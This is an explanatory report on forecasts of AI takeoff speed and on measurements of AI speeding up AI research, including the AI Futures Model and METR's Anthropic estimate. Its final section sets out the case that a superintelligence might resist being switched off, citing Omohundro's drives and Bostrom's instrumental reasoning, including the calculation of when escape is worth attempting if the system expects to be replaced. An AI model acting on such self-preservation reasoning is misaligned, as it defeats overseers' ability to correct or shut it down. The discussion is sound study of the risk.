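Much of the predicted speed comes from a few judgements. The forecasters worked out r from their own estimate of how long people would take to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, and used values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different points. The lower value is in the upper half of Eth and Davidson's range for a fixed supply of chips, which was 0.5 to 2, and the higher value is well above that range.

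### Davidson and Houlden's three inputs (August 2025)

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden tried to put probabilities on the size of an explosion. Their model starts when a company can replace each of its AI researchers with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast. The supply of chips then stays fixed. They ran the model many times with different values for three main inputs:

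| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden estimated the initial speed-up in several ways. Five AI researchers who were asked directly gave answers that implied a speed-up of about 10 times. Other researchers had told the *AI 2027* team that they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, which implied a speed-up of 21 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

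They reached their value of r through a series of adjustments to the image-recognition figure:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Further gains from methods applied after the main training | 4 |
| Experimental compute no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for easy gains at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
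| Ideas get harder to find before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The second row doubles r. Davidson and Houlden chose that factor of 2 as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. If the other steps stay the same, using 1.7 gives an r of about 1.0 and using 2.5 gives about 1.5, so this one uncertain step can determine whether progress accelerates at all.

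The limits of software are even harder to estimate. They guessed that human learning is 100 to a million times as efficient as training the first such AI, and that software could become 10,000 to 10 billion times as efficient as human learning. One reason to expect so much room for improvement is that a brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, far fewer than developers would use to train a network of that size. In the model, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit.

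The results are:

| AI progress at recent rates | Chance it happens within one year | Chance it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic. A laboratory would make a similar advance starting with AI that already matched the laboratory's own researchers.

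The initial speed-up explains much of the 60%. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of AI progress, so fitting three years of total progress into one requires software to move at six times its recent pace, and the median initial speed-up is already eight times. At first, the median r makes each doubling take about 97% as long as the one before, so the acceleration would be hard to notice. Fitting ten years of progress into one would require software to average 20 times its recent pace. Most runs reach that only if progress keeps accelerating and the limits are far away.

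Allowing time to retrain the AI hardly changed the results. The ten-year figure rose from about 20% to 32% when the model started with weaker AI that gradually speeds up research, though Davidson and Houlden also used more favourable values of r and the limits for that version.

The model assumes that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, check their safety or get legal advice. It also assumes smooth trends, which excludes both a radically new method and the possibility that present methods stop working. But it holds the supply of chips fixed, which makes its forecast cautious, since companies would probably keep buying more. Overall, the paper gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the typical one in the *AI 2027* forecast.

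### The AI Futures Model (December 2025)

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* calculations with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a single model that covers both dates and takeoff speed. It divides the path into three stages.

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and guessed how long the tasks would have to be for an AI to reach this stage. They slowed the trend to account for limits on chips, money and staff, and sped it up to account for the help that AI gives its own developers. They also assumed that the trend would get steeper, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have no finite limit on this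 measure. Without this last assumption, Kokotajlo's forecast for the Automated Coder was five years later, in 2034.

In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An Automated Coder can write more experiments than the laboratory has chips to run, so writing code even faster helps less and less, but choosing better experiments still helps. Lifland initially estimated that the best researcher at a company gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. An AI that matches the best researcher's taste and can also do all the coding is a Superhuman AI Researcher.

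The third stage runs from there to superintelligence. In the model, a superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin that separates the best humans from the median professional.

Whether the explosion then continues depends mainly on whether AI's taste improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding good ideas. Taste improves as AI becomes more capable, so each experiment yields more. If it improves fast enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. Otherwise, the explosion gradually ends, and the company needs more computing power to reach superintelligence.

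With Lifland's median values, growth would slow if only taste were improving, and each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. In *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months in both cases, four doublings take about 32 months with Lifland's values and 15 months with those in *AI 2027*. The uncertainty is large, though, and doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations.

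Lifland then adjusted the results for things the model leaves out. His chances of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence were:

| Time taken | Model with Lifland's inputs | After his adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

The adjustment for three years is larger because AI could also help to design chips, build factories and expand the economy. These take longer to pay off than better software, but three years might be enough. AI researchers might also turn to problems that need fewer experiments. Even so, Lifland gave a 40% chance that the passage would take three years or more.

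Only some of the inputs come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusted the model's predictions of takeoff speed less than its predictions of dates, because few people have studied what happens after AI takes over research. He expected little new evidence on takeoff speed during 2026.

### How the forecasts changed in 2026

The dates soon started moving closer:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
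|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the first move mostly to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo now thought the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the task length he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one.

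By August they preferred to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19 times an engineer's unaided speed, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. That simple calculation gives May 2028, but he got his earlier date from the full model and other evidence.

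In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were still far from certain. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070. The team also changed the model to include the time a company needs to train a new AI with each batch of better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. From this update on, the team assumed in its forecasts that development would go as fast as is technically feasible, so a government ban or a voluntary pause would not make the forecasts wrong.

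The forecast changed much more on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused most of the speedup. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a pace below 4%.

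All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%.

The update also gives a 35–65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Such an AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The forecasters consider a Superhuman AI Researcher more likely by that date because it only has to take over AI research. The range doesn't apply to superintelligence, which by their definition has to be much further ahead of the best humans.

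They used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold pace in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

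The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Most of them depend on information from Anthropic, and an error in METR's estimate would affect more than one. The forecasters got the February date by keeping only the rare simulations that matched METR's figure. Their model had given that figure less than a 4% chance. If that was because of an error in the model, the simulations they kept may be wrong too. They looked for an error but reached no strong conclusion, and they warned that they had published quickly because of the urgency.

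In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the dates should move closer but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027 instead of treating it as a possibility. He also thinks most of the news should not have surprised anyone who believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own progress.

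### How accurate the forecasts have been

In February 2026, two of the forecasters reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% by July. In August they put it at roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

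Individual results varied widely around the average. *AI 2027* predicted that the best AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in chips and staff.

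In February, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research was among the quantities furthest behind the scenario, and it is the one a takeoff depends on most. In November, METR's estimate put it five months ahead. Either the actual speed-up grew very quickly in those nine months, or one of the two estimates is badly wrong. A pace averaged over revenue, test scores and data centres is therefore a poor guide to when the feedback loop will take hold.

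The forecasters have erred in both directions. The *AI 2027* model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and it contained a bug that overstated the help from early AI. In December 2025, correcting these and other problems pushed the forecast for fully automated coding back by three to five years. New evidence reversed most of that delay within eleven months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo compare their results with a 2025 survey of AI forecasts, whose respondents made similar errors. Respondents predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be 88% by the end of that year, but it was 81%. The leading AI companies together earned about twice as much revenue as respondents had predicted.

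Progress has been only somewhat slower than in a scenario with very early dates, which is a good reason not to dismiss such dates. This pace is much weaker evidence about how long a takeoff would last, because nobody has yet seen AI go from automated coding to superintelligence. Even someone who predicted revenue and test scores perfectly could be wrong about whether r is above 1.

### Does any model contain a spontaneous arrival?

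In none of these models does a superintelligence appear without people building it, and none begins with an unexplained jump to superintelligence:

| Model | Length of takeoff | Signs beforehand | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | About 3 years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, then less than a year to superintelligence | AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to the economy | Pay for chips, research and ever larger training runs |
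| *GATE*, 2025 | None given, as the model stops at full automation | Rising automation, growth and investment | Put a large share of output back into AI |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | No single figure; doublings of software could shrink to days | Faster software progress inside companies | Hand AI research over to AI |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | About a year from automated coding | Superhuman coders, then superhuman researchers | Keep using each AI to build the next |
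| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | About a 60% chance of 3 years' progress within one year | AI that can do all AI research | Put that AI to work and not pause |
| AI Futures Model, 2025 | Lifland's estimate: 30% under a year, 60% under three years, from an Automated Coder | An Automated Coder, then a Superhuman AI Researcher | Keep developing at full speed |

However, the models can't rule out a sudden arrival, because smooth progress is one of their assumptions. None of them covers the kind of brain-like method Byrnes expects. They are more useful for showing that a takeoff could be very fast even without a new method of that kind.

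Most of the early signs would also appear first inside a few companies. Outsiders can see data centres and revenue, but they can't easily tell how good an AI is at choosing experiments. Eth and Davidson therefore wanted companies to measure their software progress regularly and disclose the results to trusted outsiders. They thought these measurements might reveal an approaching explosion while people could still prevent it, since the steps leading up to one "would all be human choices".

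## How strong the self-improvement loop is in 2026

In 2026, AI companies began to publish a few measurements of how much AI helps their own research. In September, Cunningham and colleagues combined these with older estimates to judge whether this help was already enough for progress to accelerate by itself. They concluded that it wasn't, but that the self-improvement loop seemed to be getting stronger. Seven weeks later, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts earlier.

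### From better software to more research

Better software makes a model more capable, a more capable model adds to the laboratory's research effort, and the extra research leads to better software. Cunningham and colleagues put a number on each of these steps and multiply the three:

loop strength = capability gained from better software × research effort gained from capability × returns to research

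The earlier formula for loop strength was a sum. The product used here usually gives a different number but crosses the threshold of 1 at the same point. In the example where AI's contribution halved because people still had to do some of the work, the sum was 0.8 and the product is 0.6.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Among past models, ten times as much training computation added about 15 points. They assume that software ten times as efficient would add the same amount, which gives a capability factor of 6.5 (15 divided by the natural logarithm of 10).

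The estimate sets returns to research (r in the takeoff models) at 1. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year, and so did the staff and chips that laboratories used for research. With r at 1, the product reaches 1 only if each extra index point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster, but by April 2026 Anthropic's staff said it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. The loop strength is then 6.5 × 0.09 × 1, or just under 0.6.

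If a laboratory makes its software 10% more efficient, its next model gains about 0.6 of a point. If each point raises research effort by 15%, effort rises by about 10%, which is enough to find another 10% gain in efficiency, and the cycle repeats. At 9% a point, research effort rises by less than 6%, the gain after that is about 3%, and the effect soon dies away.

### Which inputs are guesses

Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for how much research effort rises with capability. They think the fourfold figure, which is the staff's estimate, is very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are a different model's score. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and lack of detail, and cited research showing how badly people answer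 such questions. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research as a whole, which also depends on chips.

These problems suggest that the average is below 9%. But the newest models probably add more per point than the average, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models now make them about 12 times as productive. At 15% a point, going from 4 times to 12 times would take seven or eight points. If the newer models are fewer points ahead than that, the loop has already passed the threshold by this measure, which is still no more reliable than before.

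The value of 1 for r is also uncertain. It relies on a 2024 estimate of progress in the main training run alone. In a 2026 estimate that includes later training, efficiency rises tenfold a year. If research inputs were still only tripling, r would be 2.1 and the loop strength about 1.2, above the threshold.

However, research inputs have probably been growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If such agents accounted for a tenth of a laboratory's research spending while growing at that rate, the laboratory's total research inputs would be growing almost sevenfold a year. That would make r 1.2 and bring the loop strength back down to 0.7. Only the companies have the spending records to show which case is closest to the truth.

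### What the laboratories report

The share of OpenAI's research compute used by its agents rose a hundredfold, so it must have started at 1% or less. The agents could now be using 5% of the compute or most of it. The rise does show that OpenAI considers its agents valuable enough to give them chips that could have run experiments instead. This kind of growth also has to stop soon, because a laboratory can't keep speeding up by moving chips to its agents once they have most of the chips.

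In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Writing code is only part of research, so this doesn't mean that discoveries have also increased eightfold.

Anthropic has also compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. This is a more useful sign than the amount of code, because takeoff in the AI Futures Model depends on skill at choosing good experiments. In other tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation problems, but they often fail at complex debugging.

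### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an investigation inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

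METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said the true figure could easily be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

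Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may understate their ability, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming less useful for measuring progress because they are getting too easy for its newest models.

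Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the newest unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only the public models, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that the acceleration in late 2025 did not come from faster growth in training compute, but thought that causes other than AI probably contributed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Acceleration can therefore come from a new method as well as from AI helping with research. The 80% figure is the part of METR's estimate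 most relevant to the self-improvement loop and the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, according to Cotra.

### How much of the evidence is public

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR writes that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the main conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers can see the conclusions, the benchmark analysis and a table describing what was removed. The removed material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

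The redacted evidence might not settle the matter even if Anthropic published it. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain.

Anthropic has also described its own progress more cautiously in public than in private. In a risk report published in August, it put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

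Under Anthropic's own safety policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when it roughly doubles the pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, an important change in the speed of AI progress went unannounced for months, and the public learned of it only because Anthropic had allowed an outside review.

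### What a doubled pace implies

The estimate surprised many experts. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, calculated how much AI must be helping individual researchers if it has doubled overall progress. Part of that progress comes from larger training runs, which are not growing faster than before, so software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the total.

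Researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and chips matter about equally, doubling the speed of software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so her estimate is roughly ten times the labour. She means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

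Her figure is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report, but the agreement only weakly supports either number. For example, if experiments matter more than she assumes, the same doubling would require much more than ten times the labour.

A doubled pace also doesn't show that the loop strength has reached 1. If hiring and new chips alone would produce 10 units of software progress a year, then at a loop strength of 0.6 those gains help produce another 6, which help produce another 3.6, and so on, for a total of 25. Software would then improve two and a half times as fast as without the loop, but it would not keep accelerating. So METR's estimate is compatible with a loop strength of 0.6 or with one already above 1. Cotra warns that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, and that compounding depends on the loop continuing to strengthen.

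### Naam's case against an explosion

Five weeks before METR's report, the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam made a detailed case for a much weaker loop in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to advance incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology, and he accepts that he may be underestimating it, as many forecasters have.

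Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's main arguments. Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, and that each improvement in AI should speed up research less than the last. He also argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money, and that progress had shown no sign of accelerating. He adds that laboratories may need better AI just to maintain their current speed, because ideas are getting harder to find. In a later article, he argues that large groups of AI agents are less effective than many people believe.

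A shortfall of 5 to 10 times means a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, while a strength of 0.6 needs to rise by only about two-thirds to reach 1. Naam's chart of the loop uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, so the gap must come mainly from his inputs. The most uncertain input is how much research effort each index point adds. If the other two inputs are those of Cunningham and colleagues, Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2 corresponds to only 1.5% to 3% a point. At that rate, AI would have raised research effort by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6 over 16 points, instead of 4.

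They describe a second method that can produce figures this low. A company that spends its money well will keep buying staff, chips and AI work until an extra dollar spent on any of them brings the same benefit. The share of its research budget spent on running AI then indicates how much AI contributes. They cite estimates implying that a model one point better is worth about as much as having 15% to 30% more copies of the old one. If running AI takes 10% of the research budget, each point adds 1.5% to 3% to research effort, which is the same as Naam's range. If it takes 30%, the loop strength is between 0.3 and 0.6.

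This second method might underestimate AI's contribution, because budgets can lag behind tools that improve every few months. Estimates based on staff surveys probably overestimate it. Nobody outside the companies knows the true share, so both 0.15 and 0.6 are possible values for the period before autumn 2026.

METR's report makes the lower figure harder to defend. In the example with 10 units of progress, a loop strength of 0.2 would raise the total to only 12.5, far less than the doubling or tripling of software progress that Cotra calculates. Naam's argument that progress is not accelerating no longer fits the evidence from Anthropic, though he could reply that the company's speed-up is a temporary effect of giving its agents many more chips.

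The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a similar case without denying the acceleration. According to Smith, they find that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. Ideas can get harder to find while r stays above 1, as long as each doubling of cumulative research effort still more than doubles software efficiency.

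### Shortages of chips and data

An AI laboratory can run far more AI researchers than it has human ones, but they all have to share its chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, much more slowly than the number of AI researchers could grow.

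The effect of this shortage depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If labour and chips matter equally and a laboratory can partly make up for a lack of one with the other, a hundred times the labour with the same chips makes progress ten times as fast. If researchers already have more good ideas than they can test, adding researchers barely speeds up progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing to estimate which case is closer to the truth, but their results were inconclusive.

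Training runs can cause a shortage as well. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that software efficiency in the main training run had risen about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many improvements may therefore be useful only with a lot of training computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which A is software efficiency, T is training compute, and capability is T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller:

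| A | T | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the third row, software has become ten times better without making the model any more capable. If real progress works even partly like this, the capability factor of 6.5 is too high for a fixed supply of chips.

Companies can buy more chips, but they need power, money and permission to build. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But better AI also brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, a slower loop that the estimate of 0.6 leaves out.

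*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence that a shortage won't soon slow Anthropic down, but Mowshowitz points out that the company redacted the analysis behind the finding.

Data could run short even if chips don't. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most progress credited to algorithms comes from better data. Developers have learned to filter out bad text, and they pay for large collections of practice problems. Filtering may help only once, since it can't add anything a collection lacks. But developers can keep making new practice problems, and AI may be able to help.

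Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tested part of this argument by comparing training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, but that the data improved mostly because people found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. He argues that finding such methods is ordinary machine-learning research, which AI could take over without help from experts in other fields.

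This is a good answer for the main training run, which is what the study covered. It is less convincing for later training in subjects such as medicine or management, where somebody has to know what a good result looks like.

### Progress on tasks that are easy to check

AI learns fastest on tasks where software can check the results, such as writing code, proving theorems or making a program run faster. Much AI research consists of such tasks. The self-improvement loop could therefore make AI superhuman at improving algorithms without making it superhuman at everything else.

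Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which helps with research on algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability has to improve for the loop to continue. They think narrow capability is more likely to accelerate in the near term, and that this might bring breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while messier work improves slowly. Reed (2026) goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that automating AI research is not enough to produce a superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

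A narrow loop could also run out of things to improve. For instance, if software uses a chip at 50% of its possible speed, AI can at most double that speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of training that are easy to test and then has to wait for progress on the rest. Testing a new design for a large model is much slower and more expensive than testing whether a program runs faster.

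The use of AI outside the laboratories gives some support to the idea that broad gains lag behind. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This result partly reflects how slowly firms adopt new tools, so it doesn't show that the models lack broad ability.

Patel accepts that today's AI is narrow. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. But he expects superintelligence by 2030, because software can check general improvements in AI too. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

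Patel also argues that methods found on one kind of task tend to work on others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind language models, for translation, then used it to generate text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the models proved useful much more widely. He imagines a future system, perhaps GPT-7 or GPT-8, that is good enough at AI research to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

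Cindy Wu objected to this in a reply to Patel on X. She argued that the hard part is defining a measure that a model can't satisfy by cheating, and building the data and practice tasks that go with it. Predicting unseen text is very hard to cheat on, but a model's average error is a poor guide to which abilities it has, as the dispute over emergence showed. Video games test learning more directly, though skill at learning games may not carry over to running a company or judging a legal argument.

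Patel's examples show that narrow work has produced broad gains several times. In each case, however, people noticed that a method might be useful elsewhere and adapted it. Whether AI can do this itself is one of the main questions for a test of automated research. METR's figure doesn't answer it, because it measures progress on well-specified tasks. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life", according to Bot Mutiny.

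### Measurements that would settle the disagreement

The most useful number would be how much research effort each additional index point adds, measured on successive models. A laboratory could randomly assign the new model to some teams and the old one to others, then compare their progress on real research over several weeks. If r and the capability factor are about right, a gain of well over 15% per point would put the loop above the threshold, and a gain of 3% would support Naam. The test would have to measure finished improvements to models, because relying on lines of code and staff opinions makes the present estimates so unreliable.

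Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is rising and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments, data and running AI. These figures would largely settle the value of r and reveal fewer trade secrets than details of any one algorithm. To find out how badly chips limit research, companies could randomly give teams different amounts of labour and computing. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

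A laboratory's rate of progress after its inputs stopped growing would also be useful evidence. If its software kept improving faster and faster for a year with the same number of staff and chips, and the same share of chips given to AI agents, the loop's strength would almost certainly be above 1. No leading company is likely to hold its inputs constant for that long, but an outside group with full access to the records could estimate how much of the acceleration remains after subtracting the effect of input growth.

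Testing for broad gains would require tasks that developers had not trained models on or targeted. Evaluators could give each new model long, messy jobs from a secret, changing set. If scores on these jobs rose as fast as scores on code and mathematics, Patel's view that research gains spread would look much stronger.

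## Why a superintelligence might be impossible to stop

Even if an AI became superintelligent within days, people could in principle still cut its power. The argument that they would fail has four premises:

1. The system has goals that being switched off would frustrate.
2. It is capable enough to foresee an attempt to switch it off and prevent it.
3. It can get the resources it needs.
4. No rival or institution is strong enough to resist it.

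Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together a 41% chance. They can therefore consistently find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion.

### Why a machine might avoid being switched off

The first premise doesn't require a fear of death. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all advanced AI systems would try to protect themselves, keep their goals from being changed, and acquire resources.

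Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, explains why a superintelligence might resist being switched off. Suppose a system's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It puts no value on its own existence, but it will calculate more digits if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Survival is then an instrumental goal, one that is useful for achieving another goal. The same reasoning applies to a system whose goal is to make paperclips, cure a disease or run a profitable company. All of these systems would also have reasons to acquire money, computers and energy.

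A modest goal doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. A system whose goal is to make 32 paperclips and be as certain as possible that it has succeeded could keep checking its count. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the system still has a reason to keep running if checking has no downside and it has nothing more useful to do.

Bostrom thinks that for software, which can copy itself, preserving goals matters even more than survival. This affects how hard a system would resist shutdown. Suppose it expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it escapes, and none if it tries and fails. If its operators plan to replace it with a model that has different goals, obeying also achieves nothing, so even a 1% chance of escape is worth taking. If the replacement would pursue the same goal and achieve 90 units, resisting makes sense only if the chance of escape is above 90%. A system that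 cares only about what happens before Friday has no reason to resist a shutdown on Saturday.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's former chief AI scientist, rejects the first premise. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that evolution gave animals their drives to survive and dominate, and that intelligence doesn't produce such drives by itself. Bostrom agrees that a machine need not have a survival instinct. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" for this reason, and compares an instrumental goal to filing a tax return, which people do to avoid trouble rather than to satisfy an urge. An AI could likewise avoid shutdown as a means to some other goal, without any urge to survive.

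LeCun's better reply is that designers can add goals or limits that make a system accept shutdown. Bostrom's argument allows for this, since he thinks people could deliberately build a superintelligence with almost any goal. The first premise then depends on how well training works. Developers don't write a model's goals or abilities directly, so they have to test whether it really accepts being switched off. The premise is also doubtful for a system that answers one question at a time and has no lasting goals. It is more plausible for agents that work towards a goal for days, which companies build because they are more useful.

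### Outwitting people and overpowering them

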